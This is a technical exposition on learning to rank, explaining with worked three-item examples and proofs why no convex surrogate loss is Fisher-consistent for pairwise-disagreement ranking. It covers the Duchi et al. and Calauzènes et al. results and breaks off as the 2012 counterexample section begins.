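# Why no convex surrogate loss is Fisher-consistent for ranking items from pairwise comparisons

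## Ranking by scores, surrogate losses and Fisher consistency

Learning to rank is the branch of machine learning concerned with ordering items, such as web pages for a search query, products for a shopper, or candidate answers to a question. The usual method gives each item a numerical score and sorts the items by score. Models often learn the scores from pairwise comparisons, each of which records that some judge preferred item A to item B. Training adjusts the scores to minimize a convex function of them, called the training loss. A minimal requirement for this procedure is Fisher consistency, which means that, with unlimited data and a model able to represent any function, minimizing the training loss also produces the correct ranking. Papers from 2010 to 2026 prove that, for some natural definitions of "the correct ranking", no convex loss is Fisher-consistent.

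### Judgements about one prompt

Take one prompt, three answers to it, and a pool of judges. Each judge reads only two of the answers and reports which is better. Write p_ij for the probability that a randomly drawn judgement compares i with j and goes to i. These comparison probabilities add up to 1 over all ordered pairs, because every judgement is exactly one event of the form "i beats j". Suppose that

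p_12 = 0.54, p_23 = 0.30, p_31 = 0.10, p_32 = 0.06,

with p_21 and p_13 both zero.

Each of these numbers depends on both how often judges compare a pair and which answer they prefer. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) divides p_ij by p_ij + p_ji to get the win rate within the pair. In the example, 54% of judgements compare answers 1 and 2, and all of them favour 1. Another 36% compare 2 with 3, and five in six of those favour 2. The remaining 10% compare 1 with 3, and all of those favour 3. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle. The example is meant to illustrate the arithmetic, not to be realistic. A single population of judges with consistent preferences would not produce win rates this lopsided; it would take inconsistent judges, or different kinds of judge for different pairs.

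Data of this form are common because relevance scores for every item are expensive to collect and hard to trust, as Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013) observe in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*. They also note that a search engine's users click on only one or two results. They cite many psychological studies of how inconsistently people assign numbers to many objects, and other work finding that people are quite good at telling two things apart.

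### From scores to a ranking

A scoring function f takes the prompt with its k items and returns a score vector s = (s_1, …, s_k), one real number per item. Sorting the items from highest to lowest score gives the ranking. Calauzènes and Usunier, in *On ranking via sorting by estimated expected utility*, call this the score-and-sort approach and connect it to the information retrieval principle that a system should order documents by their estimated probability of relevance. If an item's score may depend on the other items in the list, f can reproduce any rule that assigns rankings to prompts. The difficulty, they note, is learning f from noisy supervision.

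Only the order of the scores matters for the ranking, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it. Some authors remove this freedom by fixing the sum of the scores. For instance, Cheng and Duchi (2026), in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, require the k scores to sum to zero.

The differences between scores can carry meaning too, if one is willing to assume a model of how judges behave. The most popular such model, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each item a fixed score and sets

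probability that i wins, when judges compare i with j = σ(s_i − s_j), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equivalently, the log-odds log(p_ij / p_ji) equal s_i − s_j. Fitting the model by maximum likelihood means minimizing the average of log(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j))) over the observed judgements "i beats j". This is the logistic loss, the usual training loss for the reward models that steer language models. Pukdee and colleagues show that the assumption holds exactly when each item i can be assigned a positive number h_i such that p_ij / p_ji = h_i / h_j for every pair that judges compare.

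The running example violates that condition because majorities for 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1 would require s_1 > s_2 > s_3 > s_1. *Mind the Gap* (2026) likewise concludes that no single score per response can capture cyclic preferences. Milder violations are common. According to *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), Bradley–Terry and its variants often fit real comparison data poorly.

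Statisticians have long known that maximum likelihood recovers the Bradley–Terry scores when the data follow the model. Fisher consistency requires the right ranking for every possible set of comparison probabilities, including those with cyclic preferences, and not only for those that fit the model. A loss can therefore work very well on Bradley–Terry data and still not be Fisher-consistent.

### Why training uses a different loss

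The task loss is the loss we care about, and in ranking it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2, and the task loss is 1 if the ranking contradicts this and 0 otherwise. The scores (2, 1, 0) and (1.01, 1, 0) both have a loss of 0, but the loss jumps to 1 at (0.99, 1, 0). The loss is flat everywhere except at the jump, so its gradient is zero and doesn't show an optimizer how to change the scores. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010) therefore describe direct minimization as generally infeasible in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* and use a surrogate loss instead, as practitioners do.

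A surrogate loss φ(s, (i, j)) assigns a penalty to the score vector s when the judgement is "i beats j". Unlike the task loss, it depends on the values of the scores, not only on their order. The theory assumes that φ is bounded below, so that its expectation has a finite greatest lower bound. Examples include the logistic loss and the hinge loss, max(1 − (s_i − s_j), 0), which is positive when s_i − s_j is less than 1.

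Both are convex in the scores. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph:

φ(t s + (1 − t) s′) ≤ t φ(s) + (1 − t) φ(s′) for every t between 0 and 1.

Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, and fast algorithms exist for finding it. Averages of convex functions are convex, so the average loss over a dataset keeps this property. Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari note in *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking* that without convexity, finding a good local optimum may require intensive computation. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) add a statistical reason in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*. Minimizing a well-behaved surrogate has a regularizing effect, and one can prove error bounds for very rich classes of functions for which no comparable bounds hold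 under the task loss.

The computational argument for convex surrogates is strongest when the scores are linear in the model's parameters, because the surrogate is then also convex in the parameters. With a neural network, the surrogate is not convex in the parameters, whatever the loss. The impossibility theorems still apply because they concern convexity in the scores, and the logistic loss is convex in the scores whatever model produces them.

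### Fisher consistency

Let R(f) be the expected task loss of a scoring function f and R_φ(f) its expected surrogate loss. The surrogate φ is Fisher-consistent for the task loss if, for every data distribution and every sequence of scoring functions f_1, f_2, …,

R_φ(f_n) → inf R_φ implies R(f_n) → inf R.

Here "inf" is the greatest lower bound over all scoring functions. The definition uses sequences because sometimes no scoring function attains the bound. For example, if judges always prefer answer 1 to answer 2, the logistic loss on that pair keeps falling toward zero as s_1 − s_2 grows but never reaches it.

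An equivalent version looks at one prompt at a time, and nearly all the proofs use it. For a single prompt, the distribution is just the list p of comparison probabilities, and the scoring function is just a vector s. The expected surrogate loss becomes

R_φ(s | p) = Σ p_ij φ(s, (i, j)),

summed over ordered pairs, with R(s | p) for the corresponding task loss. The requirement is that for every p and every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that any s whose expected surrogate loss lies within δ of its infimum has an expected task loss within ε of its own. Calauzènes and colleagues take this condition, which the ranking literature calls calibration, from general results by Steinwart. For ranking it simplifies further. A finite list of items has finitely many orders, so for each p the expected task loss takes finitely many values, and one can drop ε: every score vector close enough to the surrogate's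 infimum must sort into an optimal order.

The two versions agree because f is unrestricted. We can choose its score vector separately for each prompt, so minimizing the total amounts to minimizing prompt by prompt. Conversely, if the condition fails for some p, then a dataset consisting of a single prompt with those comparison probabilities violates the sequence version. One such p is therefore enough to refute Fisher consistency, and the impossibility proofs work by finding one.

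Bartlett and colleagues distinguish the error due to a finite sample, the error due to a limited class of functions, and the error due to replacing the task loss with a surrogate. Fisher consistency concerns only the last. Its definition takes expectations over the true distribution, which presupposes unlimited data, and lets f range over all measurable functions, which excludes only functions too irregular to have a well-defined expectation. So neither more comparisons nor a larger network can correct an inconsistent loss on a distribution where it fails. The same loss may still rank correctly on many other distributions, perhaps including all those that occur in a given application. Consistency also doesn't guarantee good rankings in practice, since the model may be too small or the data too few.

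### The success in binary classification

With only two classes to tell apart, convex surrogates behave about as well as anyone could wish. The label Y is +1 or −1, the model outputs a real number f(x), and the prediction is its sign. A margin loss φ penalizes the product Y f(x), which is positive exactly when the prediction is right. If η is the probability of the label +1 at some input, the expected surrogate loss of the output α there is

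C_η(α) = η φ(α) + (1 − η) φ(−α).

Consistency requires that whenever η differs from 1/2, outputs without the correct sign do strictly worse than the best output. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a convex φ meets this requirement if and only if it is differentiable at 0 with φ′(0) < 0.

If φ is differentiable at 0, the slope of C_η there is (2η − 1) φ′(0). When η > 1/2 and φ′(0) < 0, this slope is negative, so a small positive output has a lower expected loss than zero. By convexity, no negative output has a lower expected loss than zero. Restricting outputs to zero or below therefore raises the minimum expected loss. For example, with η = 0.7 and the exponential loss φ(α) = e^(−α), which AdaBoost uses, the minimum is about 0.917, at α ≈ 0.42, while the lowest value without a positive output is 1.

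Both halves of the condition are necessary. If φ′(0) is zero or positive, moving α from zero towards the correct sign does not lower the expected loss. To show why φ must also be differentiable at zero, Bartlett and colleagues use a loss equal to e^(−2α) for α ≤ 0 and e^(−α) for α > 0. This loss is strictly convex and always decreasing, but it has a kink at zero. For every η between 1/3 and 2/3, the expected loss is lowest at α = 0, so the output does not reflect even a 60% majority. The commonly used exponential, logistic, hinge and truncated quadratic losses have no kink at zero and satisfy both halves of the condition.

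The same authors also bound the excess classification error in terms of the excess surrogate loss. For each consistent loss φ, they construct a function ψ, positive for positive arguments, such that ψ(R(f) − inf R) ≤ R_φ(f) − inf R_φ for every f. For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = |θ|, so the excess classification error never exceeds the excess hinge loss.

Ranking two items is binary classification with α = s_1 − s_2 and η = p_12, where the task is to predict which item wins more often. With more items, one could sum a good margin loss over every judged pair, and Duchi and colleagues describe the natural hope that the binary guarantees would carry over. Checking whether they do requires first defining the right order. In binary classification, the right prediction is clearly the more probable label, but when the majority preferences among three items form a cycle, there are several candidates for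 the right order.

### Three targets

Pairwise disagreement counts the judgements that a ranking contradicts. Its expected value is

D(s) = Σ p_ij · 1[s_i < s_j],

where 1[·] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Authors differ over ties: Calauzènes and colleagues average over the ways of breaking them, while Duchi and co-authors charge a tie in one direction only. Both groups also allow a judge to state several preferences at once, provided they contain no circle. For the running example, where each judge states one preference and no scores tie, the six possible orders cost as follows.

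| Order, best first | Judgements contradicted | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 over 1; 3 over 2 | 0.16 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 over 3 | 0.30 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 over 3; 3 over 1 | 0.40 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 over 2; 3 over 2 | 0.60 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 over 2; 3 over 1; 3 over 2 | 0.70 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 over 2; 2 over 3 | 0.84 |

The best order under pairwise disagreement is 1, 2, 3. It puts answer 3 last even though every judge who compared 3 with 1 preferred 3, because only a tenth of the judges made that comparison.

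A second natural target ranks items by their net wins, the probability of winning a random judgement minus the probability of losing one:

w_i = Σ_j (p_ij − p_ji).

Answer 1 wins 0.54 and loses 0.10, for a net 0.44. Answer 2 wins 0.30 and loses 0.60, for −0.30, and answer 3 wins 0.16 and loses 0.30, for −0.14. The order is 1, 3, 2. Answer 2 ranks last even though it beats answer 3 in five-sixths of their comparisons, because most of its comparisons are against answer 1, which always beats it.

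If judges compare all pairs equally often, net wins give the same order as the Borda count, an old voting rule that in this setting ranks each item by its chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. Duchi and colleagues discuss the Borda count as a way of extracting scores from comparisons. The order by net wins can depend on how often judges compare each pair. If the win rates in the example stay the same but judges see each pair a third of the time, the net wins of answers 1, 2 and 3 become 0, −0.11 and 0.11, which moves answer 3 to the top and makes the order 3, 1, 2.

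Normalized wins, the target that Cheng and Duchi use, adjust for how often each opponent loses. For every opponent j they compute the share of j's losses that item i inflicted,

C_ij = p_ij / Σ_l p_lj,

where the sum runs over all items l other than j. They set C_ii = 0 and, if j never loses, spread its column equally over the other items. The ranking follows the row sums of the matrix C. The task loss is all-or-nothing: 1 if the scores misorder, or tie, any two items with different row sums, and 0 otherwise. Cheng and Duchi refer for this kind of scheme to Keener (1993), in *The Perron-Frobenius Theorem and the Ranking of Football Teams*, who was concerned with ranking teams in uneven paired competition.

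In the example, answer 1 accounts for 0.54 of answer 2's 0.60 in losses and none of answer 3's, so its row sum is 0.9. Answer 2 accounts for all of answer 3's losses and none of answer 1's, for a row sum of 1.0. Answer 3 accounts for all of answer 1's losses and a tenth of answer 2's, for a row sum of 1.1. The resulting order is 3, 2, 1, which is the reverse of the order that minimizes pairwise disagreement and has the most disagreement of any order in the table. This rule gives a lot of weight to a rare win over an item that hardly ever loses. When there are only two items, they always tie, because each accounts for all of the other's losses. Binary classification is linked to pairwise disagreement and net wins, but not to this target.

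Each of these orders is defensible. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, there are at least three items, and judges compare every pair equally often, then all three targets rank the items by their Bradley–Terry scores. The targets can give different orders when the model fails or when judges compare some pairs more often than others, and both happen in the running example.

Whether a loss is Fisher-consistent is therefore a meaningful question only once we specify which ranking counts as correct. In the running example, each of the three targets has a single best order, and the three orders differ. A consistent loss must drive the scores into a best order on every distribution, so no surrogate loss, convex or not, can be Fisher-consistent for two of these targets at once. The logistic loss sorts the example as 1, 2, 3, which is correct for pairwise disagreement but wrong for net wins and normalized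 wins.

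## 2010: common pairwise losses fail with three items

In the running example, the logistic loss sorts the answers into the order with the least pairwise disagreement. Duchi and colleagues showed in 2010 that it doesn't do so on every distribution, and that three items are enough to make it fail. Their result covers surrogate losses that apply a convex function g to the winner's score minus the loser's:

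φ(s, (i, j)) = g(s_i − s_j).

Several well-known methods differ mainly in their choice of g. RankBoost, which builds a scoring function by adding up many weak ones, uses the exponential loss g(t) = e^(−t). Ranking support vector machines (ranking SVMs) use the hinge loss, and fitting a Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic loss. The target in the 2010 paper is pairwise disagreement.

### Minimizing pairwise disagreement is NP-hard

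The paper's first argument concerns computing time. An algorithm is fast, as the term is used here, if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem whose proposed solutions can be checked fast. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would therefore imply P = NP, which Duchi and colleagues call "a widely doubted proposition".

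Finding the order with the least pairwise disagreement is NP-hard because it includes minimum feedback arc set, a problem already known to be NP-hard. In that problem, points are joined by arrows, and the goal is to find the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle. It becomes a ranking problem if the points are items and each of the m arrows is a judgement "i beats j" with probability 1/m. A ranking's expected disagreement is then the number of arrows that point upwards in it, divided by m. Removing those arrows leaves only downward ones, which cannot form a cycle. Conversely, once a set of removals has broken every cycle, the items can be ordered so that all remaining arrows point down. The best ranking therefore identifies the smallest set of arrows to remove. Each judge compares only one pair, so the problem is hard even for the simplest kind of data.

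Suppose some convex surrogate were Fisher-consistent for pairwise disagreement. For any p, sorting the items by any score vector close enough to the surrogate's minimum would then give a best order. One could therefore solve the NP-hard problem by minimizing a convex function accurately enough and sorting the result. For most convex functions, standard methods reach accuracy ε in time polynomial in the number of items multiplied by log(1/ε). Duchi and colleagues conclude that most convex surrogates are inconsistent unless P = NP.

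This argument does not prove that every convex surrogate is inconsistent. It assumes that P and NP differ, which nobody has proved. It also needs a loss that can be minimized quickly, which convexity alone doesn't guarantee. The loss might be slow to evaluate, or the required ε might be so small that log(1/ε) outgrows every polynomial in the number of items. Fisher consistency only requires that some sufficient accuracy exists for each p. Finally, NP-hardness concerns what happens as the number of items grows. Three items have only six possible orders, which can be checked by hand, so the argument leaves open whether a convex loss could be consistent for lists of three. Calauzènes and colleagues therefore treat the general claim as a conjecture, which they proved in 2012 without assuming anything about computation.

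### A failure of the logistic loss

For the losses of the form g(s_i − s_j), Duchi and colleagues did not need the complexity argument, because a direct calculation with three items refutes consistency. Take the comparison probabilities

p_12 = 0.40, p_13 = 0.26, p_31 = 0.25, p_23 = 0.09,

with p_21 and p_32 both zero. The majority preferences form no cycle: 1 beats 2 and 3, and 2 beats 3. The order 1, 2, 3 contradicts only the judgements for 3 over 1 and costs 0.25. No other order is as cheap.

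Minimizing the expected logistic loss gives s_1 − s_2 ≈ 1.61 and s_2 − s_3 ≈ −1.04, which ranks the items 1, 3, 2. This order also contradicts the judgements for 2 over 3, which raises its ranking loss to 0.34. Even exact optimization gives this wrong order, because the minimum expected logistic loss is about 0.565, while every score vector with s_2 ≥ s_3 has an expected logistic loss of at least about 0.597.

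The scores come out this way because judges disagree about 1 and 3 but not about 1 and 2. Nearly half of the judges who compare 1 with 3 prefer 3, so a large gap between their scores would increase the loss, and the gap at the minimum is only about 0.58. Every judge who compares 1 with 2 prefers 1, so widening that gap keeps lowering the loss on 40% of the judgements. The loss is therefore lowest when item 2 scores below item 3. The 9% of judgements that favour 2 over 3 are too few to prevent this.

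### The three-item lemma

The same distribution defeats every convex g, as a lemma in the 2010 paper shows. Let h_ij be the average weight that training gives to the judgement "i beats j". If each judge compares one pair and all judgements count equally, then h_ij = p_ij. Suppose that the only judgements are 1 over 2, 2 over 3, 1 over 3 and 3 over 1, that all four occur, and that 1 over 3 is more common than 3 over 1. Every ranking must contradict one side of the dispute between 1 and 3, and only the order 1, 2, 3 contradicts the smaller side and nothing else. The expected surrogate loss is

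W(s) = h_12 g(s_1 − s_2) + h_13 g(s_1 − s_3) + h_23 g(s_2 − s_3) + h_31 g(s_3 − s_1).

The lemma states that if g is convex with a negative slope at zero, and if

h_23 < h_31 h_12 / (h_13 + h_12),

then minimizing W does not produce the order 1, 2, 3. Requiring a negative slope at zero excludes nothing of interest, because by the binary classification result a convex g without it already fails with two items.

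First, W has a minimum at finite scores. The differences s_1 − s_2, s_2 − s_3 and s_3 − s_1 add up to zero, so if the scores spread far apart, at least one difference is far below zero. A convex function with a negative slope at zero grows without limit as its argument decreases, and the other terms of W are bounded below.

At the minimum, the derivative of W with respect to each score is zero. Write γ_ij for the slope g′(s_i − s_j). The derivatives with respect to s_1 and s_2 give

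(1) h_12 γ_12 + h_13 γ_13 = h_31 γ_31,

(2) h_12 γ_12 = h_23 γ_23.

Assume, for contradiction, that the minimum has s_1 > s_2 > s_3. The slope of a convex function never decreases from left to right, so a larger score difference has a slope at least as large. Three facts follow:

- γ_13 ≥ γ_12, because s_1 − s_3 is larger than s_1 − s_2.
- γ_23 ≥ γ_31, because s_2 − s_3 is positive and s_3 − s_1 is negative.
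- γ_31 < 0, because s_3 − s_1 is negative and g already has a negative slope at zero.

The slope γ_12 must also be negative. If it were zero or more, γ_13 would be too, and the left side of (1) could not equal the right side, which is negative.

Next, rearrange (1) as h_13 γ_13 = h_31 γ_31 − h_12 γ_12. Replacing γ_31 by γ_23 can only increase the right side, and by (2), γ_23 equals (h_12 / h_23) γ_12. Therefore

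h_13 γ_13 ≤ (h_31 h_12 / h_23 − h_12) γ_12.

Since γ_13 ≥ γ_12, the left side is at least h_13 γ_12. Dividing by γ_12, which is negative, reverses the inequality:

h_13 ≥ h_31 h_12 / h_23 − h_12, or equivalently h_23 ≥ h_31 h_12 / (h_13 + h_12).

This contradicts the lemma's condition, so the minimum cannot have s_1 > s_2 > s_3. If g has a kink, its slope there can be any number between the slopes on either side, and the argument still holds. In the example, h_23 is 0.09, which is below the threshold of 0.25 × 0.40 / 0.66 ≈ 0.152.

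The proof uses only the convexity of g and its slope at zero, and the condition involves only the weights, so trying another convex g cannot help on such a distribution. A mirror-image condition, h_12 < h_31 h_23 / (h_13 + h_23), also rules out the correct order, this time because there are too few judgements for 1 over 2. In the slides for their conference talk, Duchi and colleagues explain the mirror-image case by the shape of g. The judgement "3 beats 1" lies on the steep left side of the curve, so lowering s_1 reduces the loss there by more than it adds elsewhere, and item 1 can fall below item 2. Under pairwise disagreement, however, once the majority for 1 over 3 determines the order of those two items, the opposing minority does not affect where item 2 belongs.

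### Failure persists under low noise

One might object that the logistic example is simply a difficult case. Its net wins are 0.41, −0.31 and −0.10, so sorting by net wins also puts item 3 above item 2. Duchi and colleagues therefore looked for distributions on which any reasonable method ought to succeed. Define the lead of i over j as

d_ij = p_ij − p_ji.

A distribution is low-noise if, whenever i leads j and j leads k, the lead of i over k is at least the sum of the other two:

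d_ik ≥ d_ij + d_jk.

This is the triangle inequality reversed. It rules out cycles among the majority preferences, so a best order is easy to find by following every majority. It also means that indirect evidence (i over j and j over k) always agrees with direct evidence (i over k).

Convex losses fail even here. In one of the paper's proofs, Duchi and colleagues use the distribution

p_12 = 0.25, p_23 = 0.01, p_13 = 0.50, p_31 = 0.24.

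The lead of 1 over 3 is 0.26, the sum of 0.25 and 0.01, so the distribution is low-noise. The best order is 1, 2, 3. But the threshold in the lemma is 0.24 × 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.08, well above p_23. Minimizing the three common losses gives the following scores.

| Function g | s_1 − s_2 | s_2 − s_3 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.82 | −1.40 | 1, 3, 2 |
| Logistic | 3.26 | −2.47 | 1, 3, 2 |
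| Hinge | 1 | 0 | 1, then 2 and 3 tied |

The error here is small in practice, but it still violates Fisher consistency. The order 1, 3, 2 has a loss of 0.25, close to the best order's 0.24, because only one judgement in a hundred compares 2 with 3.

The paper's theorem on low-noise data is more general. It lets a judge attach a strength a to each preference, such as the difference between two ratings, and the task loss increases by a when a ranking contradicts that preference. The surrogate loss for preferring i to j is h(a) g(s_i − s_j). Duchi and colleagues prove that no continuous, increasing h with h(0) = 0 makes this surrogate consistent, even on low-noise data. In their counterexample, half of the judges prefer 1 to 2 and 1 to 3, and the other half prefer 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. If the preference for 2 over 3 is weak enough, its weight falls below the lemma's threshold while the data stay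 low-noise. In 2013 Duchi and colleagues extended the theorem to any h with h(0) = 0.

Another natural fix is to encourage a wider gap between the scores when the preference is stronger. Such a margin-based loss has the form g(s_i − s_j − h(a)). If all preferences have the same strength, h(a) is a constant c, and the loss is g shifted by c, which is still a convex function of s_i − s_j. The lemma applies to this shifted function, so the loss also fails on the low-noise distribution above.

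"Low-noise" is a misleading name for this condition when judges compare all pairs equally often and state only which item they prefer. Suppose that i beats j in 90% of their comparisons and j beats k in 90% of theirs. Each lead, the share of wins minus the share of losses, is 0.8. The condition then requires i to lead k by at least 1.6, but no lead can exceed 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, i would beat k about 98.8% of the time, a lead of about 0.98. With equal numbers of comparisons, Bradley–Terry data whose scores all differ never satisfy the condition, yet minimizing the logistic loss ranks the items correctly. The condition is much better suited to data in which judges also state how strongly they prefer an item. If each strength is the difference between two ratings, the leads add up exactly and the condition holds.

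*A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* (2014) uses the same name for a different condition, which holds for every Bradley–Terry distribution and some others. Under this condition, both a version of the Borda count and maximum likelihood for the Bradley–Terry model converge to an optimal ranking. This is consistent with the failure of the logistic loss in the table, because that failure depends on uneven comparisons, with 74% of the judgements comparing 1 with 3 and only 1% comparing 2 with 3.

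At a minimum of the expected logistic loss, each item's predicted probability of winning a judgement equals its actual one:

Σ_j (p_ij + p_ji) σ(s_i − s_j) = Σ_j p_ij.

If judges compare all pairs equally often, p_ij + p_ji is the same for every pair, and the left side is larger for an item with a higher score. The scores therefore rank the items by probability of winning, which is also their order by net wins. So with equal comparisons, the logistic loss can fail to minimize pairwise disagreement only where the net-wins order also fails.

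### A linear loss that sorts by net wins

Duchi and colleagues also found a convex loss that handles the low-noise case. It replaces the curved function g by a straight line and adds a penalty on the scores themselves:

φ(s, (i, j)) = s_j − s_i + ν Σ_l r(s_l),

where ν is a positive constant and r is strictly convex and eventually grows faster than any linear function. The penalty is necessary, since without it one could lower the loss without limit by spreading the scores apart.

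In the expected loss, item i's score appears with coefficient −p_ij for each opponent it beats and +p_ji for each opponent that beats it. Collecting these terms gives

R_φ(s | p) = Σ_i [ν r(s_i) − w_i s_i],

where w_i is item i's net wins. The expression splits into one separate problem per item. Setting each derivative to zero yields

r′(s_i) = w_i / ν.

Because r is strictly convex, r′ is strictly increasing, so an item with more net wins gets a higher score. With ν = 1 and r(t) = t²/2, the scores are the net wins. Duchi and colleagues state the result for any r that is strictly convex and grows fast enough, but r also needs to be differentiable. For example, r(t) = t² + |t| has a kink at zero, so every item whose net wins lie between −ν and ν would get a score of zero.

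This derivation holds for every p, so with a differentiable r, the linear loss is Fisher-consistent for the order by net wins, with no condition on the noise. Its scores differ from those of the earlier losses because each judgement has the same effect on them, however badly the current scores contradict it. *Consistent Multilabel Ranking through Univariate Losses* (2012) gives a similar explanation for the related problem of ordering the labels that apply to an instance. A nonlinear pairwise loss is inconsistent there because it transforms the difference between two labels' probabilities, not each probability separately. The paper also notes that a linear pairwise loss with a penalty can be rewritten as a loss on individual labels.

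For pairwise disagreement, the linear loss is correct only when the net-wins order is also a best order. If the majority preferences contain no cycle, a best order follows all of them. The linear loss then succeeds exactly when

p_ik > p_ki implies w_i > w_k.

This condition requires the winner of each pair to have more net wins overall than the loser. The logistic example violates it because item 2 beats item 3 but has fewer net wins.

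Every low-noise distribution satisfies this condition on net wins. To see why, suppose i leads k, and compare their leads over any other item j. If k leads j, the low-noise condition gives d_ij ≥ d_ik + d_kj, so i leads j by more than k does. If j leads i, it gives d_jk ≥ d_ji + d_ik, so k trails j by more than i does. In the remaining cases, i is at least level with j and k is at most level with j. Item i therefore does at least as well as k against every other item and beats k directly, so w_i > w_k. In the low-noise example, the net wins are 0.51, −0.24 and −0.27, so the linear loss recovers the order 1, 2, 3, though the margin between the last two is small. Some distributions that are not low-noise also satisfy the condition on net wins.

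### The movie-rating experiment

Duchi and colleagues compared how well the linear loss and the pairwise hinge and logistic losses ranked films for each user in a MovieLens dataset, which contains 100,000 ratings from 1 to 5 that 943 users gave to 1,682 films. All three methods learned a scoring function that was linear in features such as the film's age, genre and average rating, and the ratings from users with similar or dissimilar tastes. The training data were pairs of films that the same user had rated, weighted by the difference between the two ratings. This weighting makes the preferences low-noise.

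Each result is a mean over 15 training runs, with 40,000 pairs held out for testing. The test loss was pairwise disagreement, again weighted by rating differences. With 20,000 training pairs, it was 0.465 for the linear loss, 0.478 for the hinge loss and 0.479 for the logistic loss. With 160,000 pairs, they were 0.461, 0.474 and 0.474. The standard errors ranged from 0.004 to 0.010. The linear loss had the lowest mean test loss at all five training sizes and the lowest test loss in all but one of the individual runs.

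The advantage was consistent but small, about 3% of the test loss, and Fisher inconsistency is unlikely to explain it directly. The three-item lemma requires contradictory judgements, some for 1 over 3 and some for 3 over 1. Here each user is a separate ranking problem, and one user's ratings never contradict each other in this way. With an unrestricted scoring function and unlimited data, the hinge and logistic losses would also have ordered each user's films correctly. The difference must therefore come from the limited linear model, the finite sample or the details of training. The experiment shows that the linear loss can compete with the standard ones on real ratings. Duchi and colleagues add that its minimizer has a closed form, so finding it takes little computation.

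## 2012: no convex loss works for pairwise disagreement

If two score vectors nearly minimize a convex loss, their average does too, but sorting by the average of two good score vectors can give a bad order. Calauzènes and colleagues used this in 2012 to prove that no surrogate loss that is convex in the scores is Fisher-consistent for pairwise disagreement. Unlike the 2010 results, the theorem does not assume P ≠ NP or a loss of the form g(s_i − s_j). The loss for a judgement can be any convex function of the whole score vector. Three items are again enough for a counterexample. In 2013, Duchi and colleagues still stated the general result with the proviso "unless P = NP", which the 2012 theorem had made unnecessary.

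A judge may again state several preferences at once. These preferences form a graph with an arrow for each "i beats j". In the proof, p stands for the probabilities of the possible graphs.

### Averages of near-minimizers

Fix p, and call a score vector a δ-minimizer if its expected surrogate loss is less than δ above the infimum. If u and v are both δ-minimizers and φ is convex, then for every t between 0 and 1

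R_φ(t u + (1 − t) v | p) ≤ t R_φ(u | p) + (1 − t) R_φ(v | p) < inf R_φ + δ.

The whole segment between u and v therefore consists of δ-minimizers. In other words, the δ-minimizers form a convex set.

If φ is consistent, then for small enough δ, sorting the items by the scores of any δ-minimizer gives a best order. When some scores tie, every way of breaking the tie must give a best order, because the 2012 paper averages the task loss over all the ways of breaking it.

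Suppose that p has two best orders. If some δ-minimizers sort into one and some into the other, then every score vector on the segments between them must also sort into a best order, which will turn out to be impossible for some p. But a loss might avoid this problem by always producing the same one of the two orders. The definition of consistency allows this at a single p, so the proof also has to use nearby distributions.

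### Every best order must appear

Theorem 2 of the paper states that φ is consistent if and only if, for every p, there is a δ > 0 such that sorting the δ-minimizers produces all the best orders and no others. Producing no others is the definition of consistency, and the theorem adds that all the best orders must appear.

The proof uses the surrogate cost of an order, which is the infimum of the expected surrogate loss over the score vectors that can sort into that order. The leading orders are those with the lowest surrogate cost. Since there are finitely many orders, a positive gap separates the leading ones from the rest. For any δ below this gap, the δ-minimizers sort into exactly the leading orders. Consistency then means that, for every p, all leading orders are best orders. The remaining step is to prove the converse, that every best order is a leading order.

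Let σ be a best order for p, and let q be a distribution for which σ is the only best order. Mix a little of q into p:

p′ = (1 − η) p + η q.

The order σ is best under both p and q, and every other order is strictly worse under q. So σ is the only best order for p′, however small η is. Consistency then requires σ to be the only leading order at p′ as well.

A small enough perturbation cannot turn an order that was not leading at p into a leading one at p′. We can assume φ is never negative, since adding a constant to it does not change which orders lead. Then R_φ(s | p′) ≥ (1 − η) R_φ(s | p) for every s, so no order's surrogate risk falls by more than the fraction η. The lowest surrogate risk over all orders can rise only slightly, because the risk of a fixed score vector that was nearly optimal at p changes only slightly. So for small η, an order whose risk was above the lowest at p is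 still above it at p′. Since σ leads at p′, it must already have been leading at p. Calauzènes and colleagues obtain this step from a general theorem on the continuity of such infima.

The argument needs a suitable q for every order σ, which the paper's Lemma 7 provides. For each item i, take the graph in which i beats every other item and there are no other arrows. A ranking contradicts one arrow for each item it places above i, so its loss on this graph is the number of items above i. Now let q give these k graphs positive probabilities that decrease from the first item of σ to the last. The expected loss is the sum, over all items, of the probability of each item's graph times the number of items ranked above that item. This sum is smallest only when the items are ranked in decreasing order of their graphs' probabilities, which is the order σ.

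None of this uses convexity, so Theorem 2 also holds for non-convex losses.

### Items that change places must be able to tie

Theorem 3 adds the assumption that φ is convex. Suppose φ is also consistent, and one best order puts item i above item j while another puts i below j. By Theorem 2, there are δ-minimizers u and v that sort into these two orders, so u_i ≥ u_j and v_i ≤ v_j. As s moves along the segment from u to v, s_i − s_j changes continuously from at least zero to at most zero, so it equals zero somewhere on the segment.

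At that point s_i = s_j, and s is still a δ-minimizer, so every way of breaking its ties gives a best order. Two of these orders place i and j next to each other and differ only in which comes first. A convex consistent loss can therefore exist only if, whenever best orders disagree about two items, some pair of best orders differs only by swapping those two items as neighbours. This condition involves only the task loss, so a single p that violates it rules out every convex surrogate loss.

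### The counterexample

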